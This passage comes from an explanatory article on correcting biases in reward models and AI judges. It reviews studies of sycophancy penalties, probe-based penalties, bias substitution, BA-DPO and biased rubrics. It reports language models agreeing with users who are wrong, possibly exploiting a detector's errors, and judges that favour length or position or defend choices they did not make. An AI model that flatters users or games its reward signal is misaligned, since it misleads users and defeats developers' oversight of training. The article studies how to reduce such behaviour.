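Here β is the optimization pressure, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. The penalty is zero when training would not have increased agreement. In the earlier example, raters chose the agreeing answer 55% of the time and the answers were otherwise alike. The formula gives a penalty of 0.20, the same as the reward gap, and at β = 10 the model keeps agreeing 30% of the time instead of rising to 76%. The penalized policy is the closest to the result of ordinary training among all policies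 that agree no more than the base policy does, so it should keep most of what the model learned from the ratings.

The penalty only stops agreement from increasing, so a base policy that accepts 30% of false claims will still accept 30% after training. Applying the penalty also requires detecting that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues warn that agreement is hard to detect, because people often imply their views and an answer can endorse them through selective framing. A model trained against an unreliable detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

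Detecting that the user is wrong may be harder still, because it takes knowledge that many raters lack. A penalty that ignores whether the user is right also makes the model agree less often with users who are right. With the same penalty of 0.20 and β = 10, a model that would have agreed with 95% of correct users would agree with only 72%.

Shapira's team did not train a model with this penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman had already tried a simpler version in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). They trained a linear probe, a small classifier, to detect sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

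The probe needed only about 400 labelled examples, but when these were all questions of opinion, it learned to penalize any agreement, which would include agreeing that the earth is round. Papadatos and Freedman therefore added questions with known answers, and labelled agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong.

Papadatos and Freedman tested the correction by asking for comments on 300 poems, sometimes adding that they liked or disliked the poem. With the public reward model UltraRM, best-of-N sampling selected comments that followed the user's opinion more closely as N rose to 32. With the corrected reward, the comments followed it less. However, the test resembled the training, because nearly a quarter of the probe's training examples were also comments on poems the user liked or disliked. They also left open whether the correction made the comments worse in other ways.

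### Erasing a trait from the reward model

Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases from inside the reward model. For hedging, they averaged the reward model's internal state over answers that began with a hedge, then over the same answers without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. From the internal state h of each new answer, they removed the part that lay along this direction:

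h′ = h − (p·h)p

The reward model then scores what is left. This worked fairly well for length, hedging and the position of an answer in a list. Reward models penalized hedged answers less heavily, and their average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell by less than one percentage point. When length-corrected reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to school mathematics problems, 62.8% of their picks were correct, compared with 62.1% before the correction.

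The right removal strength varied between reward models. Completely removing the directions for stated confidence raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

Several newer reward models had an unexpected bias toward short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long answers, and the models now sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

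The method did not cleanly correct sycophancy. Fein's team took questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

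The probe for comments on poems may have worked better because the task was easier. A user's liking for a poem shouldn't change an assessment of it, so a correction can always push against the user's opinion. The right response to a factual claim depends on whether the claim is true, and a single direction for "agreement" doesn't contain that information.

### When the bias moves to another trait

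Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for a correction that reduces one bias but pushes the model toward another. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a penalty of up to 8 reward points for every 100 tokens in the answer, and repeated each run four times.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
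| Average stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage to both.

It is less clear that this happened because pressure moved from length to confidence. Hedges add length, so the penalty directly rewards cutting them. At the strongest setting, dropping a 12-token hedge adds 0.96 points to the score (12 × 8/100). A shorter answer also has less room to work toward the right fact, which could explain some of the lost accuracy.

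A length penalty could also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit readers had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the prompt. However, sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Developers can easily miss such side effects if they test a corrected reward model only on a fixed set of answers. Suppose two base policies each write short answers half the time and hedge half the time. Policy X hedges equally often in short and long answers, while policy Y hedges in 20% of short answers and 80% of long ones. If a length penalty makes 90% of answers short, X still hedges 50% of the time, but Y hedges only 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). The reward model is the same in both cases, so its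 scores on the fixed set are also the same.

Lamparth's team proved a general version of this. No score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overshoots, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Testers can tell these outcomes apart by tracking several traits in the trained model's own answers. The researchers recommend trying a correction on at least two base policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy each time. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift.

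They also re-tested a published length correction. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts, three of the five reward models ended up with a stronger length bias than before, now in favour of short answers.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, built a correction into direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. Their version estimates each rater's bias along with the quality of the answers:

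P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θₖ(d(A) − d(B)))

Here d is 1 if an answer has a trait the developer declared in advance and 0 if it doesn't, and θₖ is how strongly rater k favours that trait. If the raters share a preference for longer answers, training can then attribute that preference to them instead of building it into the model.

The votes can't show how much of that liking is bias. Ferrara's team used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 real raters. A markedly longer answer beat a shorter one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1. The votes would be the same whether length is worthless and raters have a bias of 1, or raters are unbiased and length is worth 1. A developer therefore has to choose how much to treat as bias, and BA-DPO's default is meant to keep the trait about as common as it was before training. In practice, ordinary training added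 96 tokens to a small model's answers and 68 to a larger model's, and BA-DPO removed about half of each increase.

The method corrects only the traits that a developer declares. Ferrara and colleagues also simulated raters who favoured answers signed with names that signalled a woman or a Black person. In the small model, ordinary training raised the share of each from about 50% to more than 96%. Declaring both traits lowered the shares to 55% and 61%. When the researchers declared only gender, in a single run, the share of names signalling a Black person stayed at 99%. The share of women's names fell only to 84%, because the model settled on names that signalled both.

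There is weak evidence that R-DPO, an older length penalty, pushes models toward more formatting in place of longer answers. At its published strength, 70% of answers contained Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text, compared with 62% after ordinary training. But the penalty also cut answers to 138 tokens and made them worse than the untrained model's. With a milder version, 63% of answers contained formatting.

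### Putting an AI judge in the rater's place

AI judges can favour an answer because of its position, as Arena's voters did. Papadatos and Freedman had GPT-4, now an old model, decide which of two comments on a poem was more positive, then swapped the order. Over 20 poems, GPT-4 changed its verdict 17.5% of the time, and 27.5% of the time when it reasoned first. To correct for this, they asked in both orders and averaged the verdicts. If a developer shuffles the answers instead, the error acts much like randomly swapped labels, weakening every preference without favouring any trait.

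Shuffling doesn't correct a preference for longer answers. When Ferrara and colleagues used a reward model to judge their larger models, the scores rose almost in step with length, from 4.9 for answers averaging 310 tokens to 6.7 for answers averaging 383. Some of the longer answers may have been better, but we can't tell which from these scores.

Automated scoring can add a bias toward the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues found that rewards correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of one model compared with others. The correlation averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, so a model could earn reward for familiar phrasing. This result and the one on length come from reward models, and AI judges that explain their verdicts may behave differently.

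Relying on one AI judge also makes its blind spots matter more. If only one human rater in ten notices an error, the reward model still learns a small penalty for it. If an AI judge always misses that kind of error, the reward model learns no penalty, however many pairs the judge labels, and if the judge always catches it, the penalty is much larger than human raters would have produced. An AI judge should therefore help with bugs inserted into code, which CriticGPT caught more often than experienced programmers did. It could do harm with missing cultural context, which AI judges mostly overlooked. Some AI judges will also defend choices they did not make.

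AI-generated preferences don't always favour sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling selected less sycophantic comments on poems when it used Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on such preferences, and more sycophantic ones when it used UltraRM, which was trained on a mixture of human and AI preferences. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM may have avoided human bias. But they add that the model that generated its training preferences was itself prone to sycophancy, and that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn the pattern.

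### Rubrics that reward agreement

A developer's instructions to an AI judge can introduce a new bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took a list of 3,602 values and picked 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers paired each rubric with another that prioritised the opposite value, then trained Llama 3.2 3B separately on each of the 40 rubrics.

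On average, the models wrongly agreed with users 39.88% of the time when the rubric stressed a value and 36.93% when it suppressed it, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The rate with a neutral judge was 37.89%, so about two points of the gap came from stressing the value and one from suppressing it. The gap had the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. The average gap rose from 1.07 points after 250 training steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped.

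The effect is modest, even though the researchers chose the values to produce it. Another 20 values, picked at random, gave gaps in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a kindly worded rubric can increase sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice.

These judges rewarded the fault because their rubrics told them to, so they did not miss it in the sense used here. A more capable judge might follow such a rubric even more closely. Fixing the problem requires someone to read the rubric and change it.

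### Principles, detailed rubrics and automatic checks

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for taking feedback from explicit rules or AI models, so that training doesn't inherit raters' biases. Anthropic has moved partly in this direction by training Claude to follow its constitution.

A written principle helps most when a judge notices a fault but gives it too little weight. If the principle puts honesty above pleasing the user, a judge who knows that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain has clear grounds to reject Answer A. The principle doesn't help a human or AI judge who shares the user's mistake.

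Claude 4.6 Opus was hardly ever sycophantic in the Meta study, but the result doesn't show whether this was because of written principles, better graders or something else.

A detailed rubric can supply knowledge that the judge lacks. Someone who knows the answer writes "says that water boils at a lower temperature at altitude" once, and a judge can apply that line to thousands of answers. But writing rubrics takes a lot of time. At ten minutes per prompt, experts would need more than 5,000 hours to cover the 31,000 prompts in the last step of InstructGPT's training. A language model can write rubrics much faster, as in the experiment on health prompts, but it will leave out any knowledge it lacks.

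Automatic checks don't need a judge, but they catch only what they test for. Running a program shows whether it works on the chosen inputs, but it won't reveal a security hole unless a test or an analyser checks for one.

Checks can also discourage unwarranted confidence if the reward takes confidence into account. Suppose a model gets 60% of a certain kind of question right and gives its confidence c as a number from 0 to 1. A reward that depends only on correctness is the same for every c. If the developer also subtracts (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average penalty is

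0.6(1 − c)² + 0.4c²

The average penalty is 0.40 when the model claims certainty and 0.24, the lowest possible, when it states 60%, so the model earns the most reward by stating its true accuracy. But the method needs an answer key, and it trains the stated number, not the tone of the prose around it.

Programs mostly can't detect other faults. A program can count words but can't determine whether the reader needed them, or whether advice about a quarrel was fair to the friend who wasn't in the conversation. People or AI still have to judge these faults, and a rubric can direct them only to harms that someone has thought of.

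Sycophancy can also increase after training, when a product gives the model information about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph user profile before each test message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points, more than twice the gap between the paired rubrics. It rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o mini). A developer who tests a correction without such profiles could therefore underestimate how often the model will agree with mistaken users in the finished product.
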